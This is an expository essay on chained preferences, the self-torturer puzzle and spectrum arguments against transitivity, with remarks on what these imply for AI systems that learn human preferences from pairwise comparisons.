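# Spectrum arguments and chained preferences as evidence of what people value

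## How small preferences are chained into large ones

A chained preference is one that nobody has stated and that someone infers by linking smaller preferences. Most such links are harmless. A person who prefers tea to coffee, and coffee to cocoa, presumably prefers tea to cocoa. Long chains of very small steps are less safe. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes a doughnut shop that he passes on his way to the train. A doughnut today would give him real pleasure and make practically no difference to his weight, health or bank account, and this is as true after a hundred doughnuts as after none. So every morning the doughnut seems worth eating. Yet eating one every morning leads to a result he doesn't want, and the pleasures along the way don't make up for it. The same problem arises with one more cigarette or one more page of a novel at bedtime.

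Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines it as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly although each choice seems to serve them well. Much of the writing on such problems is about what the person choosing should do, but there is also a puzzle for an onlooker. Suppose an AI system is trying to learn what a commuter values. On two hundred mornings it has asked whether the commuter would rather have the doughnut, and the answer was always yes. The puzzle is whether the system has learned that the commuter wants two hundred doughnuts.

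Each of those answers is a *local judgment*, a comparison between two options that differ only slightly, such as a year with 57 doughnuts and a year with 58. A direct comparison between a year with no doughnuts and a year with 200 is an *end-to-end judgment*.

### The vocabulary of preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. An agent who strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, ranks A above B, while an agent who is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, ranks them equally. If A ≻ B, then B ≻ A is false, and logicians usually treat this asymmetry as part of what strict preference means. "Better than" follows the same logic but need not describe what anyone wants. For example, a year without doughnuts could be better for someone who would deny that it is. Some of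 the hardest chains in philosophy concern what is better, and evidence of what people prefer bears on those chains only indirectly.

Some pairs of options fit none of these relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice describes Kay, for whom a six-day beach holiday with her children is neither better nor worse than a two-month course in oil painting. If the two were exactly equal, adding a seventh day at the beach would make the holiday better than the course, but it doesn't. The holiday and the course are therefore incomparable in the sense used here, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. (Some philosophers reserve "incomparable" for a stronger claim and call such pairs "incommensurable" or "on a par".) A learner that chains answers and treats every "can't say" as a tie would set the six-day holiday equal to the course and the course equal to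 the seven-day holiday, and would wrongly conclude that Kay doesn't care about the extra day.

Chaining relies on transitivity, the rule that if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. Preferences form a cycle when a series of options, each preferred to the one before, leads back to the first. The same entry gives the example of Jay, who is choosing among three jobs. Job A is very stimulating but badly paid, job C is dull but very well paid, and job B is in between on both. Jay prefers A to B because the pay gap is too small to justify giving up the more stimulating job, and prefers B to C for a similar reason. But the pay gap between A and C is large, so Jay prefers C to A.

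A utility function gives each option a number, so that A ≻ B exactly when A's number is higher. Such a function can exist only if the agent's preferences are transitive and also complete, meaning that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. No set of numbers can fit Jay's preferences, since A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The simplest kind of utility function is ordinal, which means it represents only the order of the options, so doubling every number, or squaring them all if they are positive, gives a function that represents the same preferences.

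### The inference, premise by premise

Let x₀, x₁, …, xₙ be a series of options, where xₖ is a year that contains k doughnuts. The chained inference looks like this.

1. **Local judgments.** The person prefers x₁ to x₀, x₂ to x₁, and so on, up to xₙ over xₙ₋₁. There are n of these.
2. **Transitivity.** Whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
3. **Derived preference.** So the person prefers xₙ to x₀.
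4. **End-to-end judgment.** Asked directly, the person prefers x₀ to xₙ.

Line 3 requires only repeated use of line 2. Together, x₂ ≻ x₁ and x₁ ≻ x₀ imply x₂ ≻ x₀. Adding x₃ ≻ x₂ gives x₃ ≻ x₀, and n − 1 applications give xₙ ≻ x₀. Line 4 is the reverse, x₀ ≻ xₙ, and asymmetry rules out holding both.

Dropping transitivity removes line 3 from the list, but the person's answers still form a cycle. Lines 1 and 4 lead from x₀ up to xₙ and back without any rule of inference. Someone could reject transitivity in a milder way and say that a long enough chain proves nothing about its two ends, but they would still have to explain why the direct comparison goes *against* the chain.

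The chain also needs strict preferences at every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with a single grain more. A drinker who cannot taste one grain is indifferent between neighbouring cups but still clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Indifference is not transitive here, but the drinker has no cycle of strict preferences. To see why, suppose the drinker strictly prefers one cup to another exactly when the difference in utility exceeds some threshold δ. Two strict preferences in a row then add up to a difference of more than 2δ, so strict preference stays transitive. On a single scale of value, an inability to notice small differences therefore can't by itself produce the doughnut case, in which there is something to gain every morning.

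Philosophers have built starker chains of the same form. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man who accepts imperceptible increases in an electric current in exchange for money. In other writers' chains, each step replaces a pain with one that is slightly milder but lasts much longer, or a population with a much larger one whose lives are slightly worse.

### What a person can give up

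Sorites arguments, a related family of arguments, use a vague word and many tiny steps to reach conclusions such as that a single grain of sand is a heap. In *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Asgeirsson sorts the replies to them into three kinds. One can reject a step, deny that the steps chain together, or accept the conclusion. All three also apply to arguments about preferences, where a fourth reply is possible because the premises are a person's answers.

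Rejecting a step means saying that one of the n local judgments was wrong, for example that the 140th doughnut was a bad deal. A single mistake is enough to break the chain, and long chains leave plenty of room for one. If each judgment had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, a chain of 100 would be right throughout only about 37 per cent of the time. But the mistake is hard to find. As White sets up the case, the reason for having a doughnut doesn't depend on how many came before, so any reason for having the first is an equally good reason for having the 140th. Somebody who rejects the 140th has to explain what changed.

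Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that transitivity is not a necessary condition of rationality and constrains preferences only in some cases. The philosopher Donald Davidson defended transitivity by comparing preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, he argued, it would be unclear what measuring length with numbers meant, and he thought the same of "preferred to". Cyclic preferences also raise a practical worry, since a person who has them may pay a little for each of several swaps and end up with the thing they started with. An AI that derives line 3 relies on transitivity, and so takes a side in this dispute.

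Someone might instead let the derived preference overrule the end-to-end judgment. This has some appeal when the two ends are hard to picture, because the person may understand the small comparisons best. It is much less appealing for doughnuts, because people do experience the far end of that chain and regret it.

The remaining way out is to question whether the answers all express one stable preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that some theorists think people construct their overall preferences when someone elicits them. If so, the commuter who says yes to a doughnut outside the shop and no to a year of doughnuts may have honestly answered two different questions, thinking about taste in the first case and weight in the second. The answers would then not contradict each other, but there would also be no justification for chaining them, or for chaining preferences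 among tea, coffee and cocoa. This is a serious drawback for a method that works by combining answers. The usual recipe for a reward model, a learned function that scores an AI's outputs, does not take this view. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the recipe as assuming a hidden utility and treating people's comparisons as noisy evidence of it.

### What a value learner might write down

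*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises a "preferentist" approach to AI, which considers a system safe and well behaved if it matches the preferences of one or more people. Such a system needs a definition of a preference, and it could record at least four different things.

A comparison could record what a person *says* they prefer. Records of this kind are large. *PosterReward* (2026) describes an image dataset, HPDv3, with 1.17 million annotated comparisons. Developers favour comparisons because, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) explains, people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one, and they do it more reliably. But a stated comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and that two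 reasonable annotators may disagree.

It could record what a person *would say if asked*. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and then had a language model answer survey questions in each person's place. When given the interview and other survey answers, the model matched the person's real answer 72.8 per cent of the time, against 60.4 per cent when given only demographics. People asked again two weeks later matched their own first answers 79.5 per cent of the time, so the model's predictions of attitudes came fairly close to people's own consistency. In games with real money, which are more like the trade-offs in a chain, the interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions, and the simulated players remained closer to the earnings-maximising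 choice than the real ones. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models' predictions of answers to personality questionnaires often stay close to the population average, so a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured the individual. A chain of predicted local judgments might therefore describe a typical person but be wrong about the one the AI is serving.

A third record holds what follows logically from the answers, and it grows very fast. A series with 1,000 steps has 1,001 options and 500,500 pairs. The person has judged 1,000 of those pairs, and the other 499,500 judgments follow by transitivity. Existing systems already make such inferences on a small scale. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates 20 or 40 candidate responses and shows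 the user a few pairs. The method represents the user's taste as a list of weights on features of the responses, treats each answer as "consistent and noise-free", and discards every list that would have predicted the opposite answer. The remaining lists determine which response wins, including against responses the user never compared it with.

If the user's preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, no weights can satisfy them, because the three differences in score must all be positive yet add up to zero. The algorithm then falls back on the single best-fitting estimate. This is sensible for choosing a dinner recipe, where the user sees the result and can refuse it.

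The last record is what a person *would accept after being led there*. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, discusses a similar case in a post titled *models of preferences in distant situations*. A well-off person says they would put saving ahead of consumption if they were poor, but if they actually became poor, they would put consumption first. The person doesn't hold this second judgment now and may never hold it, which is a reason not to treat it as the genuine one. It may also depend on how they became poor, since medical bankruptcy could leave them with different priorities than a dubious investment would. An AI that influences how a person reaches a situation therefore also influences the preferences it will later claim to serve.

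The four records can disagree in the commuter's case. The commuter says yes to today's doughnut but would say no to two hundred. Taken together, the daily answers logically imply a yes to the two hundred. After a year of daily doughnuts, the commuter might or might not have come to accept the two hundred, depending partly on who did the encouraging.

Human advisers rarely face this problem, because nobody has the patience to collect a thousand small comparisons from a friend and work out what they imply. An AI can ask for thousands, predict thousands more, and easily compute what follows from all of them. It can also choose which questions to ask. The active-learning methods in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* pick the pairs expected to be most informative, so that they need as few human answers as possible. A learner that assumes transitivity has little reason to ask about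 a comparison whose answer seems to follow from earlier ones. If nobody asks the end-to-end question, line 4 never enters the data, and the other three lines look consistent.

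## The self-torturer: steps too small to feel

The best-known chain of this kind is Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little between neighbouring settings that he cannot feel the change. At the start of each week he may try out any settings he likes. The dial then returns to where it was, and he chooses whether to leave it there or advance it by one. Each advance earns him $10,000, but he can never undo it.

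Neighbouring settings feel equally comfortable, so he seems to have a good reason to take the money every week. But settings that are far apart feel different, and he can foresee some so painful that he would gladly give up his fortune ($10 million at setting 1,000) to return to 0. White points out that the current will run for the rest of the man's life, so the pain at 1,000 could ruin that life without being especially intense at any moment.

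In his local judgments, the man prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999, but in his end-to-end judgment he prefers 0 to 1,000. Unlike the coffee drinker, who cannot taste a grain of sugar and so is indifferent between neighbouring cups, he strictly prefers each setting to the one below it because of the money. His ranking of the middle settings against 0 is also vague, and Quinn supposes that no test could find the first setting he ranks below 0.

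### Choosing a stopping point and keeping to it

Quinn takes the self-torturer's preferences as given and says he should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. Philosophers call this resolute choice. To find such a point, he can compare settings that are further apart, say every fiftieth one, where he can clearly feel the differences in pain.

Suppose he settles on 300. At 300 he will still prefer 301, which feels no worse and brings another $10,000, and he could advance once more and then stop. On the standard view of instrumental rationality, the purpose of reasoning is to satisfy a person's preferences, so he should not pass up something he would prefer to have, all things considered. His earlier plan changes neither the pain nor the money at 301. Quinn nevertheless holds that a reasonable strategy "still binds" if it was based on correct expectations about all the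 facts, including the man's preferences. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, quotes Quinn as finding a "quasi-deontological aspect" in rational choice. Deontological theories of ethics hold that people should sometimes keep a promise even if breaking it would have better results, and Quinn's man has to treat his own plan in much the same way.

The philosopher Michael Bratman tries to explain why the plan should have this authority. He argues that a man who abandons his resolution at 25 has little reason to think he will keep a later one, so he can expect to slide all the way down and regret it. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational man has good reason to expect that he will stop in time, since he knows the end is unacceptable. If he planned to stop at 25 but stopped at 26, which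 he prefers and which feels the same, it is hard to say what he did wrong.

White's objection concerns a man who makes no plan because he assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad. He takes the money every week and ends up at setting 1,000, wishing he had never started. He has clearly gone wrong, but he had no resolution to break. Perhaps his mistake was failing to make one, but another man with no plan might happen to stop somewhere sensible and so avoid the main error.

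A resolute man's choices are also misleading about his preferences. Someone who watched him refuse the money at setting 300 would infer that he prefers 300 to 301, but he would say he prefers 301.

### Whether every step can feel the same

In Quinn's story, no single advance of the dial makes any difference to the man's comfort. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that this can't be true of every advance. They call the wearer Alice and have her record how she feels at each notch in terms such as "no discomfort", "mild pain" and "great pain". The same notch may feel different on different occasions because of random processes in her nervous system, so she learns what share of the time she reports each level of discomfort at each notch. Two notches feel the same, in Voorhoeve and Binmore's sense, when these shares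 are identical.

Let Dₖ be the distribution of Alice's reports at notch k as she climbs the dial in order. If no advance changed this distribution, then D₀ = D₁ = … = D₁₀₀₀, because identity is transitive even if indifference is not. Alice always reports no discomfort at notch 0, so she would also have to report none at notch 1,000, where, in the story, she is in excruciating pain. At least one advance must therefore change how she feels, however finely the makers divide the current.

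Voorhoeve and Binmore illustrate this with invented figures for two neighbouring notches.

| | Notch 10 | Notch 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Probability of no discomfort | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Probability of slight discomfort | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Alice now has to decide whether $10,000 is worth a one-percentage-point higher chance of slight discomfort at any given moment for the rest of her life. She may well say yes, but the money no longer comes without a downside.

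The same reasoning sets a minimum for the average step. Between notch 0 and notch 1,000, all the probability has to move from "no discomfort" to other levels, so each advance must move at least 0.1 percentage points on average. Changes this small are real but very hard to detect. Even to tell a rate of 18 per cent from 19 per cent by the usual statistical standards, Alice would need roughly 24,000 independent reports at each notch, so after a few days of experimenting she could honestly say she had found no difference.

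Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that the limits of human senses don't imply that some change in current is too small for anyone ever to notice. Their example is a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. If the voltage climbs in tiny increments, one of them will still change the reading from 0 to 1.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy made a similar argument in 1997. In their version, as Tenenbaum and Raffman describe it, the wearer tries the settings in various orders, describes how each one feels, and then sees how often he used each description. He might have called one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent, and the next setting 96 and 4 per cent. Arntzenius and McCarthy deny that all neighbouring settings are equally comfortable. They think the wearer should expect more pain at the higher of these two settings and weigh it against the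 extra money, and that at some point on the dial the money will no longer make up for the pain.

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that these frequencies measure what the man cares about. He might care only about how he feels right now, and that he would use different words at other times doesn't create a difference in what he feels now. This is a fair point about a single moment, but he will wear the device for the rest of his life, so nearly all of what he is agreeing to happens at other times.

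### When each step hurts a little

The cycle can persist even if some advances hurt. In a revised case that Voorhoeve and Binmore take from the philosopher Erik Carlson, Alice accepts that an advance may increase her expected discomfort. She advances every time because the increase is always very slight and $10,000 is a great benefit, but the total discomfort ends up outweighing the total money. Voorhoeve and Binmore attribute her reasoning to similarity-based choice, a shortcut in which people ignore a dimension on which two options are close. They think she would revise her preferences once she saw where this reasoning led.

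Suppose that the dollar cost of pain adds up from one advance to the next, and ignore for the moment that an extra dollar matters less to the rich. If Alice would pay more than $10 million to get from 1,000 back to 0, then the thousand increases in pain cost her more than $10,000 each on average. At least one advance therefore cost her more than the $10,000 she received for it. She can't consistently hold that every increase costs less than $10,000, that the costs add up, and that the total is more than $10 million.

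In Elson's model, each advance brings 5 units of utility from money, while the disutility of pain grows by about a third with each setting. The tenth advance adds about 4.4 units of disutility, so it is worth taking. The eleventh adds about 5.8, which makes it the first bad deal, so the man should stop at 10. By setting 16 he is worse off than when he started. Elson chose these functions arbitrarily, but net utility also peaks with other functions of the same general shape.

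Real preferences are less exact, so the peak spreads out into a range of settings. For any one setting in that range, it seems incredible that advancing should stop increasing the man's utility exactly there. Elson compares this to the sorites argument about heaps of sand. On this account, not every advance increases the man's utility, even though nobody can name the first one that doesn't. Elson therefore denies that the local judgments are all true together, without denying any particular one.

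Tenenbaum and Raffman think that solutions of this kind give the wrong answer about isolated choices. They describe Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at some setting on the dial. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. He trusts their promise that there will be no more injections, and it seems obvious that he may accept. Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore require any solution to satisfy non-segmentation, the principle that the self-torturer may take the money in any isolated choice but must stop before the end when the choices come in a series. A utility function assigns each setting the same number in both situations, so it cannot support both judgments at every setting.

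How damaging this is depends on how much the injection harms Barry. If it adds a lifetime of pain that he would pay more than $100,000 to avoid, he should refuse it. Provided that harms add up, the arithmetic above implies that some advance on the dial also adds that much pain. Much of the appeal of non-segmentation seems to come from imagining that the extra pain is nothing at all. Elson concedes, however, that if a particular increase really were imperceptible, it would be hard to justify refusing $10,000 for it, and that this is a problem for every view.

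Arntzenius and McCarthy also appeal to the declining value of money, which should eventually make another payment not worth even a slight pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that this might happen too late, after the man would already give everything back, and that larger payments could delay it further. On a single scale of utility it can't happen too late, because if the total ends up below its starting value, it must have fallen at some step. The reply works against someone who relies on the declining value of money alone, but it doesn't show that the man could have a consistent utility function and still be right to advance every time.

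### Judging the series and not the step

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution keeps all the local judgments. They compare the self-torturer to someone writing a book. On a Sunday afternoon, the writer puts down the newspaper and goes back to work, although reading one more article would not have kept her from finishing the book. But if she read another article every time for that reason, she would never finish. They call writing a book a vague project, meaning that it takes many sessions of work but no particular session is necessary. Such a project requires the writer to work often enough, and permits her to work at a given moment even when she would rather do something else.

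Tenenbaum and Raffman give the self-torturer the vague project of leading a relatively pain-free life, which requires him to stop somewhere but permits any of a range of settings. If he goes all the way to 1,000, his choices are irrational as a whole, although no single choice is. They call this "top-down irrationality" and deny that an irrational series has to contain an irrational step.

Smoking provides Tenenbaum and Raffman's strongest support, because a statistical record of discomfort doesn't help there. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing a mutation that leads to cancer. Then the trade-off is the same every time, so there is no tipping point. A person with stable preferences who maximises expected utility should smoke either at every opportunity or never. But Tenenbaum and Raffman think someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits to limit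 the risk is perfectly reasonable.

White thinks the permission allows too much. Suppose a nearby nuclear plant leaks radiation while you are in your office working on an article, which you could just as easily finish at home. Working on the article is the kind of thing you need to do often, so you seem permitted to stay, but staying would be absurd. A natural principle explains why you should leave. When one option substantially helps one of your projects and the other makes no appreciable difference to any of them, you should take the first. But under the same principle, the self-torturer should take the money every week.

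Another objection, from the blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), is that our interest in avoiding pain is "not vague but merely graded", meaning that less pain is always better and there is no vague threshold to stay under. Elson supports this with the case of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a trail. Once it is too late to finish the cairn, he may as well stop gathering stones. But a self-torturer who has gone too far still has every reason not to go further, which would not be true if he only cared about staying under some threshold.

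The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou holds that whether an action serves a person's concerns depends on the larger course of action it belongs to, so she denies that one can fully assess an advance by itself. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, objects with the case of a man who could easily resolve to stop at 50 but won't, and who would continue to 1,000 if he started. On Portmore's reading of Andreou, this man should not make even the first advance. Portmore thinks the man should make it and resolve to stop at 50.

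White also denies that preferring the next setting to the present one is a decisive reason to advance. The man may advance only if doing so could have been part of a plan that would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not he adopted one. White takes from Carlson the rule that a reasonable plan stops at the highest setting the man prefers to every lower one. If he can't rank settings that finely, he should compare more widely spaced ones. He might then find that he prefers 300 to every earlier setting but clearly prefers some earlier setting to 350. This fits with non-segmentation, since the man could take 800 if the only options were 799 and 800, but he may not advance step by step to 800 when he could have stopped at 300.

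The rule requires the man to weigh options he no longer has, which looks like the mistake of counting sunk costs. White defends it with an everyday promise. If you had agreed to pick up milk on the way home and the nearby shop closed unexpectedly early, you would have a good enough excuse for coming home without any. But if you let it close while you were at the pub, you have to walk to the shop that stays open late, because you are responsible for what you did over the whole evening. The example makes the rule more plausible, although a promise involves a duty to someone else, unlike the self-torturer's choices. White also admits that the rule may not help a man who is already far past any reasonable stopping point, since it's unclear whether a plan to reach 999 would be worse than a plan to reach 998.

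Portmore asks why a man at 900 should care whether his next step would have fitted a reasonable plan, if he has no preference about such things. His own view is closer to Quinn's. He grants that every advance would be better than staying put by the man's own preferences, but denies that the man always ought to advance. Suppose a man at 50 has resolved to go no further. He could reach 51 by accident, but he can't choose to do that. To advance deliberately, he would have to drop his resolution because of the very temptation he made it to resist, which Portmore regards as a bad response to the man's reasons. Portmore holds that nobody can be obliged to do what they can do only by responding badly to their reasons. White's man never makes a plan, so Portmore adds a duty to make a resolution once going on without one risks passing every acceptable stopping point.

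Portmore accepts that, on this view, if the man could take a pill that would cause him to advance to 51, he should take it. This is odd, because taking a pill in order to get to 51 looks a lot like breaking the resolution.

### What a report of "no difference" is evidence of

These philosophers disagree about where the man goes wrong, but none concludes from his local judgments that he prefers 1,000 to 0. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a variant that helps explain why the local judgments can seem reasonable. An amnesiac self-torturer forgets each advance, blames his pain on an accidental injury, and has no reason to expect another offer. He takes the money every time and ends up in agony, yet each decision is rational given what he knows. A value learner that asks about one pair of settings at a time, without mentioning the series, puts a person in much the same position.

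Even if Alice compares two notches carefully, her answer may not hold across the whole series. Voorhoeve and Binmore suppose that how a notch feels depends partly on the notch before it. When Alice comes straight from notch 0, she reports "very great pain" 49 per cent of the time at notch 750 and 51 per cent at notch 751. When she switches back and forth between the two, she reports it exactly half the time at both. She is right that they feel the same when she switches between them, but they feel different when she comes to each from 0. Memory could have a similar effect if her recollection of the last notch always blended into what she feels now.

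An effect like this could occur at every step of the dial. Suppose pain fades so slowly that Alice never feels a change when she has just turned the dial down a notch. If she goes from 750 to 751 and back, 750 now feels exactly like 751, and the same happens with every other pair of adjacent notches. She could truthfully report that the two notches in each of the thousand pairs are equally comfortable, and that she prefers the higher one when it comes with another $10,000. But each notch could still hurt slightly more than the last on the way up, and notch 1,000 would be agony. A learner would need to know the order in which she tried the notches, or ask her to go straight from 0 to 1,000, to discover this.

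## Spectrum arguments: many fair trade-offs, one hard conclusion

A spectrum argument joins many plausible trade-offs between two dimensions, such as the intensity of a pain and its duration, into a conclusion that nearly everyone rejects. Unlike the self-torturer's puzzle, it doesn't rely on steps too small to feel. At each step the person would notice both what gets better and what gets worse, and people endorse the trade anyway. So it doesn't help to reply, as Voorhoeve and Binmore did about the self-torturer's dial, that some step must change how the person feels.

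### From torture to a hangnail

The philosopher Stuart Rachels devised the first spectrum argument against transitivity, and Larry Temkin developed it further. The version in Rachels (1998) begins with option A, one year of excruciating agony. Option B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, C is 10,000 years of slightly milder pain than B, and so on to Z, which is 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each option seems worse than the one before, because a hundredfold increase in duration outweighs a slight drop in intensity, yet Z seems better than A.

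Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, gives an exact statement of the premises.

1. Finite Spectrum: a finite series of intensities runs from torture down to a hangnail, and neighbouring intensities differ only slightly, by an amount a person can just perceive.
2. Tradeoffs: for any pain, whatever its intensity and length, there is a much longer pain of slightly lower intensity that is worse.
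3. No Hangnails for Torture: no number of years at hangnail intensity is worse than two years of torture.

The argument starts with two years of torture. By Tradeoffs, some number of years at the next intensity down is worse, some larger number of years at the intensity below that is worse still, and so on down to a hangnail. By Transitivity, some number of years with a hangnail is then worse than two years of torture, which contradicts the third premise. In reverse order, each pain in the series is better than the one before, so someone who accepted every trade would exchange those years with a hangnail for two years of torture.

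In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) describes two questions he has put to thousands of people in lecture audiences. He first asks whether it would be better to have a pain for a certain time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. He estimates that over 95 per cent choose the shorter, more intense pain. He then asks which of two very long lives would be better. One contains 15 mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of torture, which a pill afterwards wipes from memory. The other contains 16 bites a month and no torture. Again, over 95 per cent choose the second life, however long the lives last.

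A show of hands is a rough measure, but agreement on that scale is hard to dismiss, and the same people gave both answers. It is less clear what they are endorsing when they answer the question about slightly milder pain. The commuter said yes to each doughnut, but Temkin's listeners accept a general rule, because he mentions no particular intensity or duration. He then applies that rule at every point on the spectrum. The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks this makes Tradeoffs the weakest premise. He argues in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* that the judgment about torture and mosquito bites compares two starkly different things, while the rule implies a separate judgment about every neighbouring pair.

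The steps must also reach the end of the spectrum. In an earlier paper, *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, Binmore and Voorhoeve object that a series of reductions can go on forever without reaching a hangnail. If torture has intensity 100 and a hangnail has intensity 1, the series 51, 34.3, 26, and so on (1 + 100/n) keeps falling but never reaches 1. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, accepts the point and repairs the argument by requiring all the reductions to be the same size. He adds that people can probably tell apart only a finite number of intensities anyway.

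### Two ways to put a number on pain

Suppose we start with two years of torture at intensity 1, and each step cuts the intensity by 10 per cent and doubles the duration. Such cuts reach any intensity above zero in a finite number of steps. If a hangnail is about a hundredth as intense as torture, reaching it takes 44 steps. The table compares two ways of scoring badness, where i is intensity and t is duration in years.

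| Option | Intensity | Years | Badness as i × t | Badness as i(1 − e^(−t)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.865 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.884 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 8 | 6.48 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 16 | 11.7 | 0.729 |
| 45 | 0.0097 | 35 trillion | 341 billion | 0.0097 |

If badness is intensity times duration, it grows by a factor of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at every step. All the local judgments are then correct, and so is the hard conclusion. On this measure, about 206 years with a hangnail are as bad as two years of torture, so the hangnail doesn't have to last trillions of years to be worse.

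In the last column, each extra year of pain adds less to the score than the one before. As t grows, the term in brackets approaches 1, so a pain of intensity i can never score more than i. The step from option 1 to option 2 still makes things worse. But option 2 scores 0.884, and the next pain, with an intensity of 0.81, cannot score more than 0.81 even if it lasts for ever. No later step can make things worse either, so Tradeoffs is false. In general, once a pain has lasted longer than about 2.3 years (the natural logarithm of 10), no pain that is 10 per cent milder can be worse.

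It seems odd for duration to stop mattering so soon. Replacing t with t/T in the formula, where T is some number of years, can make the cap take effect more slowly. With T = 1,000, Tradeoffs fails only for pains that have already lasted about 2,300 years, which is far beyond anyone's experience. But two years of torture then score only 0.002, and a hangnail becomes worse than that after about 230 years. The hard conclusion is still true even though the chain breaks, so a false step doesn't by itself show that the end-to-end judgment is right. To keep the judgment that no length of hangnail is worse than two years of torture, T has to be less than about 205 years.

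### Populations

The most famous argument of this form concerns populations. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared A, a population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, with Z, a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living. The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that Z is better than A if Z is large enough. Most people reject it.

Parfit's mere addition argument leads towards it in small stages. The argument starts with a population, A, of 10 billion people at a welfare level of 100. Adding another 10 billion people at level 70, whose lives are well worth living, makes nobody worse off, so the new population, A+, seems no worse than A. Moving everyone to level 90, which is above A+'s average of 85, produces B. B has more total welfare than A+ and no inequality, so it seems better. B has twice as many people as A at a level 10 per cent lower, so its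 total welfare is 1.8 times as large, as in the pain case. After 44 rounds, about 1.8 × 10²³ people live at a level just under 1.

The argument has a weak step that the pain spectrum lacks. "No worse than" doesn't imply "at least as good as", because two options can be incomparable, like Kay's beach holiday and her painting course. If A+ is incomparable with A, then B can be better than A+ and still worse than A. Nebel (2018) points out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* that someone might judge that A is better than Z, that Z is better than an unequal population of the same size with lower average wellbeing, and that the unequal population is incomparable with A. These judgments violate transitivity without forming a cycle.

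Another version, which Temkin traces to the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, is about a single life. Most people think that a million years of flourishing human life would be better for the person living it than any number of years of an oyster's existence. This version concerns what one person might want for herself, whereas nobody lives through both A and Z.

### Value that depends on the comparison

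Temkin once concluded from such cases that "better than" is not transitive. He now claims only that several attractive principles, including transitivity, can't all be true. He compares himself to a juggler who has to drop one of several precious balls but can't decide which.

Temkin suggests that transitivity could fail because people use different standards for different comparisons. When two pains are close in intensity, people more or less multiply intensity by duration. When one pain would wreck a life and the other would hardly affect it, they stop multiplying. On what he calls the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on the outcome itself. Each outcome then has its own score (or range of scores), and transitivity follows because the ordering of numbers is transitive. On the Essentially Comparative View, which factors matter can depend on what the outcome is compared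 with. Two years of torture could then be better than the next pain on the list and worse than the last one.

A change of standard doesn't always produce a cycle. Bosco (2020), in *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity*, imagines someone who compares volumes by base edge for square prisms of equal height, by weight for objects made of the same material, and by water displaced for waterproof objects. The standard varies from pair to pair, but "has a greater volume than" is still transitive because each standard orders the objects by volume.

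Other standards do lead in a circle. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, invents the word "ertnog". If two people differ in height by at least two inches, the taller one is more ertnog; otherwise the heavier one is. Suppose three people are 70, 71 and 72 inches tall and weigh 180, 170 and 160 pounds, respectively. The first is more ertnog than the second, and the second more ertnog than the third, because in each pair the heights are only an inch apart and the former is heavier. But the third is more ertnog than the first, because the third is two inches taller. Each comparison depends only on the two people being compared. So Temkin needs to show that people's standards for pain work like "ertnog" and are not several rough ways of measuring one thing.

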